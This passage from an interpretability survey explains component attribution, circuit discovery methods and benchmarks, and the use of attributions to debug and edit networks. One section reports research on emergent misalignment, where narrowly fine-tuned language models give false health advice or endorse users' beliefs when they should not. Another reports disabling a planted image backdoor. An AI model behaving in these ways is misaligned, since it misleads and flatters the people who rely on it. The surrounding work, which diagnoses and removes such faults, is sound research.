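The last term prevents double counting when both justifications are present. Dividing each term equally among its axioms gives A1 a value of 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 = 7/12, as before.

Shapley values are much harder to calculate for large ontologies. *Shapley Value Computation in Ontology-Mediated Query Answering* (Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade, 2024) proves that calculating an axiom's Shapley value is #P-hard even if every axiom has the simple form "every A is a B". A fast algorithm for it would therefore also solve a large class of counting problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm. The proof turns each one-way road in a network into an axiom, so "every A is a B" follows exactly when some route leads from A to B. Finding one route is easy, but Shapley values depend on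 how many of the possible selections of roads contain a route, and counting those is #P-hard.

Sampling can still approximate an axiom's value. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 random orders are enough to estimate it to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. Because entailment is monotonic, meaning that adding axioms never removes a conclusion, a reasoner can use binary search to find the axiom in each order that completes the entailment. For an ontology of 9,629 axioms, this takes at most 14 checks per order, or about 258,000 in total. Binary search would fail in a neural network, because the output can rise and fall as components are restored.

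But an axiom that completes the entailment in one order in a million will probably never do so in such a sample, and will therefore look irrelevant. Bienvenu and colleagues show that deciding whether an axiom's value is above zero is NP-hard, even for these simple ontologies. An efficient algorithm that kept the relative error small would also solve this problem, so it almost certainly doesn't exist.

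Many applications combine an ontology with data, such as the fact that a certain dish contains crayfish. If the axioms are taken as given and the credit is divided only among the facts in the data, exact values are sometimes easy to calculate, as with the simplest queries in DL-Lite, a family of restricted description logics for querying databases. But a single axiom stating that anything with a fish-based ingredient is itself fish-based can make the problem #P-hard again, because ingredients can have ingredients of their own.

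### Scores based on justifications

Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2025), in *Shapley Revisited*, find only two of Shapley's four conditions clearly desirable for yes-or-no conclusions. Additivity is not one of them, because it concerns the sum of two outputs, and the sum of two yes-or-no answers isn't a yes-or-no answer. They ask instead that interchangeable facts get equal scores and that only irrelevant facts get zero. Other things being equal, a fact should also score higher if it belongs to a larger number of minimal sets that are enough for the conclusion, or if those sets are smaller.

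Several measures meet these requirements. One of the simplest adds up 1/(size of the set) over all the minimal sets that contain the fact. Bienvenu and colleagues defined it for data, but the same formula works for axioms and their justifications. For the koala ontology, it compares with the other measures as follows:

| Axiom | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value | Sum over justifications |
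|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 7/12 | 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6 |
| A4 | 1/2 | 3/12 | 1/2 |
| A2 and A5 | 1/2 each | 1/12 each | 1/3 each |
| A3 and A6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The new scores add up to 2, the number of justifications. They are the Shapley values for a different v, which counts the justifications present instead of indicating whether there is at least one. Dropping the last term from the formula for v above gives this new v.

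The two measures can rank the same facts differently. *Tractable Responsibility Measures for Ontology-Mediated Query Answering* (Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade, 2025) gives an example in which three minimal sets of facts each show that a dish is fish-based: {f1, f2}, {f3, f4, f5} and {f3, f6, f7}. The Shapley value ranks f1 (0.24) above f3 (0.21) because f1 leads to the conclusion with only one other fact. The sum over minimal sets ranks f3 (2/3) above f1 (1/2) because f3 appears in two of the sets. Both rankings are valid, but the second is more useful to someone who wants to undo the conclusion, since removing f3 breaks two of the three sets.

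The new measure is also easier to calculate for data. With a fixed DL-Lite ontology and a fixed query, the time needed grows polynomially with the amount of data, and an ordinary database can calculate the measure with counting queries. The axiom about fish-based ingredients makes this measure #P-hard too. Scoring axioms is also #P-hard, because the measure is #P-hard for routes through a network and the same translation turns roads into axioms.

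The new score is still easier to compute than the Shapley value once someone has listed the justifications. With 20 justifications, an axiom's new score is a sum of at most 20 fractions, while the formula for the Shapley value can have more than a million terms, one for every combination of justifications.

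## Selecting a small set of parts and testing it

To find the circuit behind a behaviour, a researcher has to choose a set of components, replace everything outside it, and measure how much of the behaviour remains. This test is needed because scores for single components don't show which set of them carries out the behaviour. The researcher can choose the set by keeping the components with the highest scores, training a mask that keeps some components and replaces the others, or tracing the computation through a more readable copy of the network.

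Many circuits consist of connections instead of whole components. To cut a connection, an experimenter replaces one component's contribution to a single later component and leaves its contributions to the others intact. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 such connections between its heads, MLPs, input and output.

### Keeping the highest-ranked parts

The simplest method is to rank the parts by score and keep the top k. But a ranking doesn't show whether two parts do the same job. In the toy network y = max(n1, n2) + n3, every neuron has a Shapley value of 1, so the scores can't be used to choose n1 and n3, which give the full output of 3, over n1 and n2, which give only 2.

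Negative scores cause another problem. In the five-neuron version, with n4 = −4 and n5 = 4, ranking by signed score puts n5 first and n4 last, so a circuit of three neurons can produce an output of 7. Ranking by absolute size puts n4 and n5 first, and together they produce 0.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how teams in a public competition tried to improve this step. One team discarded connections whose scores changed sign when it resampled the training examples. It then filled a fixed share of the circuit with the connections that had the highest positive scores, and the rest with those that had the largest absolute scores. Another team averaged the scores from several methods before ranking.

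An older algorithm, ACDC, works backwards from the output and tests one connection at a time by activation patching. It drops a connection if the output hardly changes. Each decision depends on what the algorithm has already dropped, so the order of testing matters. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) changed only the order in which ACDC visited the heads within each layer of GPT-2 small. On the John-and-Mary task, the resulting circuits had 353 connections on average, but only 174 connections appeared in every run.

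### Learning a mask

A mask gives each part a number between 0 (replace it) and 1 (keep it). In the usual form of mask learning, gradient descent adjusts these numbers to preserve the right answer, while a penalty discourages keeping many parts. Because this method tests the parts together, it can account for redundancy. However, the penalty's strength determines the circuit's size, so each size needs its own training run, and training can be unstable.

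Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, drop the penalty and train one ranking for all sizes at once. Every component starts with a score of 0. Each training step uses an input, a counterfactual input and the right answer to each:

1. **Budget.** Draw a random whole number k, from 1 to one less than the number of components.
2. **Mask.** Give component i the mask value αᵢ = σ(sᵢ + c), where sᵢ is its score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Choose c so that the mask values add up to k.
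3. **Interchange.** Run the network on the original input, but set each component to αᵢ × (the value it computes in this run) + (1 − αᵢ) × (its value on the counterfactual input).
4. **Loss.** Measure how far the output favours the original answer over the counterfactual one. The loss is low if it favours the original answer strongly.
5. **Update.** Change the scores slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

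For example, three components with scores of 2, 0 and −2 get these mask values:

| Budget | c | Score 2 | Score 0 | Score −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −1.11 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| k = 2 | 1.11 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.29 |

If the second component has the value 10 in the current run and 2 on the counterfactual input, a budget of 2 sets it to 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8. A larger budget raises every mask value without changing the components' order, so each smaller circuit fits inside the larger ones like a Russian doll, which gives the method its name. The partial values are used only in training; in the test, the top k components keep their own values and all the others take their counterfactual values.

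At the first step all scores are equal, so every mask value is k divided by the number of components. Choosing the budget k at random therefore gives a random point between the counterfactual input and the original one. Arora and colleagues prove that one step of plain gradient descent gives, on average, the same ranking as a form of integrated gradients. Later steps can improve on that ranking because they test each component while the low-scoring ones are mostly replaced.

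### Tracing an attribution graph

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, traces circuits through a more readable copy of the network. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a separately trained network with up to 30 million latents, of which only around a hundred are active at each token. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reproduce the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.

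The copy is imperfect. For an 18-layer test model, its top prediction matched the original's on 50% of prompts. (These were prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.) To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add an error term for whatever the transcoder missed. They also hold the attention weights and the scales in layer normalisation at their original values. The copy then gives exactly the original output on that prompt, and one latent's direct effect on another is a simple product:

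contribution = activation of the source × weight of the connection

A latent's input is the sum of the contributions it receives. For example, if two earlier latents have activations of 3 and 2 and connections with weights of 0.5 and −0.2, they contribute 1.5 and −0.4, for a total of 1.1. The attribution graph shows these contributions, from the prompt's tokens through the latents to the output. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by a fifth. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain, so the researchers group similar latents by hand.

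One prompt was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path goes through latents for saying that word's first letter in the right position, then to latents for saying "DAG". "National" has almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the method doesn't explain because it holds the attention weights fixed. The error terms are also unexplained, since nothing in the graph leads into them.

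The copy is built to match the original network's output, so the match is not evidence that the two networks work the same way. To test whether they do, Ameisen and colleagues shifted the original network's activations along a latent's direction. The other latents and the output generally changed as the graph predicted, but only qualitatively and with some exceptions.

### Faithfulness, CPR and CMD

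Let m be the logit difference between the right answer to the original input and the right answer to the counterfactual. The faithfulness of a circuit is

f = (m of the circuit − m with everything replaced) / (m of the full network − m with everything replaced)

If the logit difference is 4 for the full network, −2 for the fully replaced network and 2.5 for the circuit, then f = 4.5/6 = 0.75. A value of 1 means the circuit favours the right answer as strongly as the full network does. The value can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out parts that work against that answer.

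Mueller and colleagues' benchmark MIB compares methods by the faithfulness of their circuits at many sizes. People may want a circuit that does the task well or one that behaves like the full network, including its weaknesses, so MIB has a measure for each. For the first, the circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, and higher is better. For the second, the circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and lower is better.

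The five-neuron network above shows how the measures can give conflicting results. Its full output is 3, and its output is 0 when every neuron is set to 0, so f is the circuit's output divided by 3. Suppose method A adds the neurons from the highest Shapley value to the lowest, in the order n5, n1, n3, n2, n4, and method B adds them in the order n1, n3, n2, n5, n4.

| Neurons kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
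|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, method A | 0 | 1.33 | 2 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 1 |
| Faithfulness, method B | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 2.33 | 1 |

Each step adds a fifth of the network. By the trapezoid rule, which gives the first and last values half weight, method A has

CPR = 0.2 × (0/2 + 1.33 + 2 + 2.33 + 2.33 + 1/2) = 1.70

The same calculation with the distances from 1 gives method A a CMD of 0.90. Method B has a CPR of 1.10 and a CMD of 0.43. Method A is better by CPR, where higher is better, but method B is better by CMD, where 0 is best. Only method B finds a pair of neurons that reproduces the output exactly.

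### Results on MIB

MIB tests methods on the John-and-Mary task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. It uses GPT-2 small and three newer models with up to 8 billion parameters, and pairs a model with a task only if the model gets at least 75% right. Each method produces circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the network. The final test uses private data with names that don't appear in the public examples. A fifth model was trained to contain a known circuit, so MIB can check directly whether a method finds the right connections.

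In 2025, Mueller and colleagues found that integrated gradients improved on plain attribution patching, and that circuits made of connections did better than circuits made of whole components. Mask learning also did well. Counterfactual values worked better than the other common replacements for calculating the scores. For GPT-2 small on the John-and-Mary task, for example, attribution patching had a CMD of 0.29 with average values and 0.03 with counterfactual values, compared with 0.75 for a random ranking.

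That last comparison favours counterfactual values, because MIB also uses them to test the circuits. In the model with a known circuit, average values did better, scoring 0.78 against 0.73 for counterfactual values. This score is the chance that a connection from the true circuit ranks above one from outside it. A ranking can therefore do well under one kind of replacement without being the best guide to the true connections.

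Results have improved quickly since then. In their study of neurons, Arora and colleagues tested a relevance-propagation method on Llama 3.1 8B. It had the best CMD on three of five tasks and the second best on the other two. Matryoshka Attribution took first place on the official leaderboard in September 2026 with an average score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next entry. It led on every pairing of model and task, by 46% to 343%.

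The main measure here is CPR. A score of 5.6 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits favoured the right answer 5.6 times as strongly as the full network did. The method trains its ranking to raise the same logit difference that CPR is based on. The score is strong evidence that the method finds parts that support the right answer. But circuits that favour the right answer this much more strongly don't behave like the full network, so the score gives little information about how closely they match it.

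Arora and colleagues criticise CPR because faithfulness has no upper limit, so very high values at some circuit sizes can hide poor ones at others. They also object that CPR measures size on a linear scale, so circuits with up to 10% of the network account for only a tenth of the range. Even a random ranking gets a CPR of about 0.25, because its faithfulness rises from about 0 at half the network to 1 at the full network.

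Their alternative, compactness, uses the share of inputs on which the circuit still favours the right answer, so no input can count for more than 1. It averages this share over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, where the step from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the step from 10% to 100%. Matryoshka Attribution beat integrated gradients on this measure for some kinds of parts and was slightly behind for others. It could beat integrated gradients by drawing small budgets more often in training, but this lowered its CPR somewhat.

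### Several circuits that fit equally well

Even a perfect score would not show that a circuit is the only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this in networks small enough for them to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each circuit without the network's other neurons and connections, and found that 85 different circuits gave the right answer every time.

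They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. On average, 536 combinations of gates were consistent with a circuit's activations, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations of the one network. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations. In a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

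Méloux and colleagues point out that having several valid explanations may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network. They also doubt that choosing the smallest circuit solves the problem, because one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject a completely different explanation.

Chen and colleagues found the same ambiguity in a real language model. They trained a mask to find a circuit for the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small, then trained another mask with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit ranked the right name first on every test sentence. Over 20 runs, the circuits shared 11 connections when training included the penalty and 20 when it didn't, so most of the variation came from the random starting point.

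By combining circuits in this way, Chen and colleagues also found a circuit with just three connections: from the input to the first MLP, from that MLP to head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. This circuit ranked the right name first in 86.7% of cases. Cutting any one of these connections in the full network hardly changed the network's accuracy, but cutting any two reduced it to about 31%.

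Head 7 in layer 10 is the copy-suppression head, which pushes the intact network away from the right answer. The three-connection circuit supplies the content that the head reads but not the signals that determine where it attends, so the head probably weights all positions about equally. The head lowers the logits of names it reads, and the wrong name appears twice in the sentence while the right name appears once, so it would lower the wrong name's logit more. If so, the circuit gets the right answer by a shortcut that the full network doesn't use.

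Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a task that requires copying a token from an earlier sequence. The searches used tokens that were either common or rare in the training data. Connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa, even though the circuits looked specialised. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

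One study found a shared core and the other found almost none, but they used different criteria and search methods. Chen and colleagues counted only connections that appeared in all 20 runs, a much stricter requirement than appearing in most conditions. Their circuits also overlapped far more when found with ACDC and counterfactual values than with learned masks, so the number of alternatives a researcher finds depends partly on the search method.

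### Testing every subset of 12 neurons

Researchers often show that a group of neurons matters by changing the whole group at once. Goodfire, an interpretability company, removed 18 neurons from the language model Qwen3-32B, which then answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". The probability of "Scar" was 0.24 without these neurons, compared with 0.91 without 18 random neurons from the same layers. Yavuz asked how many neurons such an effect requires and whether other neurons could produce it (*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, 2026). Twelve neurons have only 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested every one. All the changes applied only to the last token of the prompt.

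The first experiment used ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, and the small model Qwen3-0.6B. Yavuz chose the neurons by the effect of setting them to zero, then measured the logit difference between the right and the wrong option. The group passed the usual checks:

- Setting the 12 neurons to zero lowered the logit difference by 27%, while 12 random neurons had no effect.
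- The effects of the subsets were almost exactly the sums of the single effects.
- The effects carried over to rephrased questions, and on ten new questions the same neurons lowered the logit difference by 24%.

But the logit difference didn't change when Yavuz gave the neurons the values they take on other capital questions, or when he used average values. The neurons had almost the same values on every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12. The answer depended on this nearly constant signal, but there was no sign that the neurons carried information about Paris or any other city. The comparison with random neurons could not reveal this, because random neurons don't supply a large constant signal.

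The second experiment used questions that need two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The intermediate answer is Simba and the final answer is Scar. Yavuz tested each of three models on 10 or 11 such questions that it could answer. He set 12 selected neurons to the values they take on the first-step question ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). He counted the answer as changed if the model then gave the intermediate answer a higher logit than the final one.

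| Model | Questions where the answer changed | Neurons needed, median (range) | Questions where separate sets each changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 4 (1–6) | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 2 (1–8) | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 2 (1–7) | 7 of 8 |

Twelve random neurons never changed an answer. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest sets that changed the answer had 4, 8 and 7 neurons in the three models. The full group was therefore rarely necessary. In 17 of the 28 cases, two sets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

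These alternatives were more common when the model had low confidence in its answer. Separate sets worked in 13 of 15 cases where the original logit difference was below 4, but in only 4 of 13 cases above that. A small gap between the answers is easier to close, so more sets can close it. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results, and the low-confidence cases also involve different questions, so the pattern needs a new test.

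Unlike the first group, these neurons were largely specific to their question. On that question, they closed the entire gap between the answers and reversed their order. Their effects carried over to rephrasings, but on other two-step questions they typically closed only 9% to 18% of the gap.

Yavuz first tested whether a set was minimal by removing one neuron at a time. This test can fail, as it does in the five-neuron network, so he later required that no smaller selection work. Even then, a set is minimal only among the 12 candidates, which he chose partly for their strong individual effects. Other neurons in the model might produce the same change, and neurons that matter only in combination may have been left out of the candidates. He also used far smaller models than Goodfire's and did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons.

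### Worse circuits with better scores

The more faithful of two circuits can also be the wrong one to choose. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared circuits of equal size from four search methods. They used KL divergence to score how closely each circuit's probabilities matched the full model's. They then measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model on new prompts or, for one task, how often it gave the correct answer. In both tests, they set the connections outside the circuit to their values from other prompts.

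On four tasks in pretrained language models, the circuit that did worse on new prompts had the better faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method. Some disagreement between faithfulness scores and performance is unavoidable, since a small change in probabilities can reverse a close decision while a larger change elsewhere leaves the answer unchanged. In the pairs where they disagreed, the circuit with the better score did only 0.9 to 2 percentage points worse on average.

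Zero ablation had much worse results. In a separate test, Geng and colleagues made circuits by swapping parts in and out of a published circuit for comparing years. When they measured faithfulness with zero ablation, the worse circuit scored higher in 53.4% of pairs, slightly more often than it would by chance. In those pairs, it was 25.5 points worse on average.

Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion. Replacing everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the parts inside it, and one circuit may work better on these unusual inputs than another. To test this, they took 100 wrongly ranked pairs of circuits and, for each pair, tried up to 50 random ways of restoring some of the excluded signals to their values in the intact model. For 96 pairs, they found a restoration that corrected the ranking both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. In 60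 of them, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough. Because the search could try so many restorations for each pair, the result shows that the surrounding signals can change the ranking, but not that they caused the original error in every case.

### Controls to expect

A comparison with random parts should use many random sets, each with the same number of parts from the same layers as the selected set, and the same kind of replacement. Yavuz drew only one random set for each question, which can't show how much the effect of random neurons varies.

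Copying in values from other inputs tests whether the parts carry information specific to the case. This control is useful even when the experiment uses a carefully chosen counterfactual. In Yavuz's second experiment, copying values from an unrelated two-step question typically closed 85% to 92% of the gap between the answers. Much of the original effect may therefore come from disrupting the right answer rather than supplying "Simba".

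Held-out inputs should include new kinds of sentences as well as new names. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used attribution patching to find circuits with 5% of GPT-2's connections for several versions of the John-and-Mary task. The circuit found on sentences with two people had a faithfulness of only 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people. A negative value means the circuit favoured the right answer less than the fully replaced network did.

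Researchers can look for alternative sets by repeating the search with different random starts, orders or examples. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends keeping the connections that most runs select and testing each circuit on every type of input. It first checked this approach on small transformers trained to follow two rules that used different components, and the tests detected the difference.

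The test must also keep only the connections the researcher reports. Many studies instead keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit. In the 75 copying circuits, this raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

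## Using the findings to debug and redesign a network

Engineers use component scores to diagnose why a trained network produces bad outputs, to edit the network, and to design its successor. A high score alone is not enough for any of these purposes. A component can contribute to a bad answer without being the best place to correct it, and a new design can work better for reasons unrelated to the finding that suggested it.

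### Tracing bad answers to SAE latents

A language model trained further on a narrow set of bad answers, such as false health advice, sometimes starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects too. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. OpenAI's interpretability team first studied it by comparing a model before and after the extra training and picking the SAE latents whose activations differed most. They then steered a model with each latent, by adding its direction to the activations or subtracting it, and had another language model grade the answers.

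Steering is too slow to try with every latent, so it can only find causes among the latents that the comparison selects. A latent can become more active after training without causing the bad answers. The comparison also requires a closely related model that doesn't have the fault.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, select the latents using the faulty model alone:

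1. **Sample.** Collect prompts to which the model sometimes responds well and sometimes badly, and keep a good and a bad completion for each.
2. **Score.** For every latent, estimate how much the loss on the bad completion would rise if the latent were held at its average. Do the same for the good completion and subtract.
3. **Average.** Average this difference over the tokens of the prompt and over all the pairs.
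4. **Steer.** Test the 100 latents with the highest averages by steering.

The second step is a form of attribution patching. Let a be the activation vector at one token of the prompt, ā its average over many prompts, d the latent's direction, and g the gradient of the completion's loss with respect to a. The estimated rise in loss is

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Suppose the projection a · d is 3 and its average is 1. If the loss on the bad completion falls by 0.2 per unit of the projection, then g · d = −0.2 and δ = 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If the loss on the good completion rises by 0.1 per unit, its δ is −0.1 × 2 = −0.2. The latent's score for this token is 0.4 − (−0.2) = 0.6.

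Both completions follow the same prompt, so the activations on the prompt are identical and only the gradients differ. A latent therefore scores highly only if its activation on the prompt is far from its average and it favours one completion over the other. The gradient alone would also pick out latents that could produce the bad completion but were not active. Like other gradient estimates, δ is inaccurate when the gradient changes a lot between a and ā.

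Dupre la Tour and Mossing first applied the method to a model trained to give inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of completions. Many of the top latents had directions close to those of words such as "fraudulent", "immoral" and "hacker". They then used 148 pairs for a second model, which sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. In both cases, they compared the top 100 latents by attribution with the 100 whose activations differed most from those in a model without the fault. More of the latents chosen by attribution could reduce the fault in the faulty model or produce it in the model without it, and their average effect was larger.

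The same latent ranked first in both cases. Adding it to models without the faults increased misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable endorsements by 40%, more than any other latent tested. It activates on heated political argument, and steering with it makes the model's answers aggressive and inflammatory, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature.

Those increases show that the latent can produce both faults, but not that it did so in the faulty models. Suppressing latents in the faulty models tests this more directly, and suppressing many of the top 100 did reduce the fault. The scores are for directions in the activations, so they don't identify which weights or training examples to change.

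### Five edits by removing components

The simplest way to act on component scores is to switch off the components that do harm. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2024 with COAR, which estimates a score for each component by removing many random sets. A component with a negative score on an image lowers the margin by which the correct class wins, so removing it should help. To avoid damaging other predictions, they look for components whose scores differ between target images, where behaviour should change, and reference images, where it should not:

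τ = (mean score on targets − mean score on references) / √(variance on targets / number of targets + variance on references / number of references)

This is the ordinary t-test statistic. Suppose a filter has a mean score of −0.30 and a variance of 0.04 on ten target images, and a mean of 0.02 and a variance of 0.01 on ten reference images. Then τ = −0.32/√0.005 ≈ −4.5, which makes the filter a good candidate for removal. The method zeroes the components with the most negative τ to improve the targets, or those with the most positive τ to make the network worse at something.

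| Aim | Components zeroed | Effect on the target | Effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct one photograph | 3 of 22,720 | "Keyboard" became "ballpoint pen" | Average margin unchanged |
| Forget the class "chain-link fence" | 8 of 22,720 | Accuracy on the class fell from 66% to 20% | Overall accuracy preserved |
| Help the worst-served group of images, bird photographs | 210 of 22,720 | Accuracy on the group rose from 64% to 83% | Average accuracy preserved |
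| The same, celebrity portraits | 26 of 22,720 | Accuracy on the group rose from 47% to 85% | Overall accuracy fell by 5% |
| Disable a backdoor | 25, about 1% | Accuracy on images with the trigger rose from 37% to 84% | Changed by at most 1% |
| Resist misleading text in images | 300, about 0.4% | Accuracy rose from 51% to 89% | Accuracy on ordinary images preserved |

The backdoor was a blue square that Shah and colleagues had added to half the aeroplane pictures in the training data, so the network often labelled pictures of other things "airplane" if they contained the square. In the last experiment, they wrote words such as "taxi" on pictures of household objects. They chose which components to edit using this artificially added text, but the edit also raised accuracy from 54% to 86% on photographs of objects with real labels attached.

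The edits needed only ten pairs of images for the backdoor, 15 pairs for the misleading text, and 20 images per group for the birds and portraits. Estimating the scores took the most computation. The forgetting of chain-link fences was incomplete. On a separate set of sketches, accuracy on that class fell from 54.9% to 27.5%, still above the network's average of 24.5% for all classes.

Shah and colleagues conclude that knowing which components matter can help with editing a network, though they did not set out to build the best editing method. Zeroing components can stop a network from using a blue square, but it is poorly suited to teaching the network a new fact.

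### Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

Meng and colleagues, who introduced causal tracing, used it to decide where to rewrite facts. Their editing method, ROME, changes the second matrix W of one MLP. At the last token of a subject such as "Eiffel Tower", the MLP's neurons have activations k, and the matrix turns them into an output v = Wk. ROME first uses gradient descent to find a different output, v*, that makes the model give the new answer. It then changes W so that k produces v*. The simplest such change is

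W′ = W + (v* − v)kᵀ / (k · k)

Multiplying by k gives v + (v* − v) = v*, as required. For another subject with activations k′, the output changes by (k · k′)/(k · k) times as much. If k = (2, 0), the output for a subject with activations (0, 3) doesn't change, and the output for one with (1, 1) changes by half as much. ROME refines this formula with statistics on the activations of many other subjects.

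If causal tracing finds where the model stores a fact, one would expect ROME to work best there. Hase and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. For each fact, they ran causal tracing on the MLP outputs, five layers at a time. Separately, they used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers, and scored each edit by

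rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

where p is the probability of the false answer. If an edit raises p from 0.02 to 0.90, the score is 0.88/0.98 ≈ 0.90.

They then measured how much of the variation in these scores a regression could explain:

| Information given to the regression | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

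Knowing where tracing located a fact was almost no help in editing it. At layer 6, the standard layer to edit in this model, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). Edits within layers 4 to 9 also successfully changed many facts that tracing had located outside that range.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. That left little variation for tracing to predict, which may partly explain this result. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or reinforcing it. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving more for tracing to explain, yet tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The largest gains came when the edit had to restore the right answer to a noised prompt, which is close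 to what causal tracing does.

Hase and colleagues suggest that causal tracing shows where a representation carries information about a fact, which isn't necessarily where an edit will best change the answer. They don't conclude that tracing is wrong. In the toy network y = max(n1, n2) + n3, with values 2, 2 and 1, most of the output of 3 comes from n1 and n2, but an editor who wants an output of 5 can still raise n3 from 1 to 3. Similarly, an edit to one transformer layer may override what other layers have added to the residual stream. ROME makes such overriding easier because it searches for whatever v* gives the new answer from the chosen layer.

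Causal tracing is more useful for coarser choices, such as which token to target. It pointed to the subject's last token, and ROME works better there than at other tokens. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo tested editing in models that fill in masked words. Edits again worked best at the last subject token, and much less well after the subject. The best layers overlapped with those found by tracing but did not match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose the layers by trying edits.

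Tracing a single fact can also lead to different layers depending on how the prompt is worded. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 with a third wording. An engineer who edits only one layer therefore can't act on all three results.

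Many researchers still choose which layers to edit by tracing. *Moir* (2026) selects the run of neighbouring layers with the largest total tracing effect in each model. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) starts from tracing but also compares eight bands of layers by editing 1,000 facts in each, which measures the results that matter to someone editing a model. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), layers chosen by tracing did slightly better on most measures than the last three layers. The largest gain was from 70.9 to 75.0, on one of two measures of how well edits carried over to related questions, but one of the two measures of how well unrelated answers survived fell from 19.8 to 17.4.

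### Editing where the model looks up a fact

A high rewrite score may not mean that the old fact is gone. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) asked whether the location of an edit affects how thoroughly it works. They used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and facts such as which sport an athlete plays. Earlier research had divided the recall of such facts into two stages, in which MLPs add the athlete's sport to the residual stream and later components extract it and turn it into an answer.

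To find the first stage, Guo and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the sport from the activations after each layer. They then trained only the MLPs in the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly, so that the model would give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. For comparison, they trained about the same number of parameters in components chosen by causal tracing and, separately, the whole model.

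The edits differed most on tests that departed from the original wording. On multiple-choice questions, models edited at the lookup stage gave the new answer more often than the others, by a margin of more than 40%. Guo and colleagues also retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. Retraining brought back as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits at the lookup stage. The edits guided by tracing had mainly changed how the model extracts the answer, so probes could still recover the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers.

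These results fit the view that locating components and editing them are different problems, but they also show that locating can help with editing if one chooses well what to look for. Methods that score components only by their effect on the output, including causal tracing, often did no better than training the whole model. Probing for the step at which the fact appears did help, though not in every case. When the aim was to change the sport of every basketball player, for instance, most choices of components worked about equally well.

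### Successful edits at random locations

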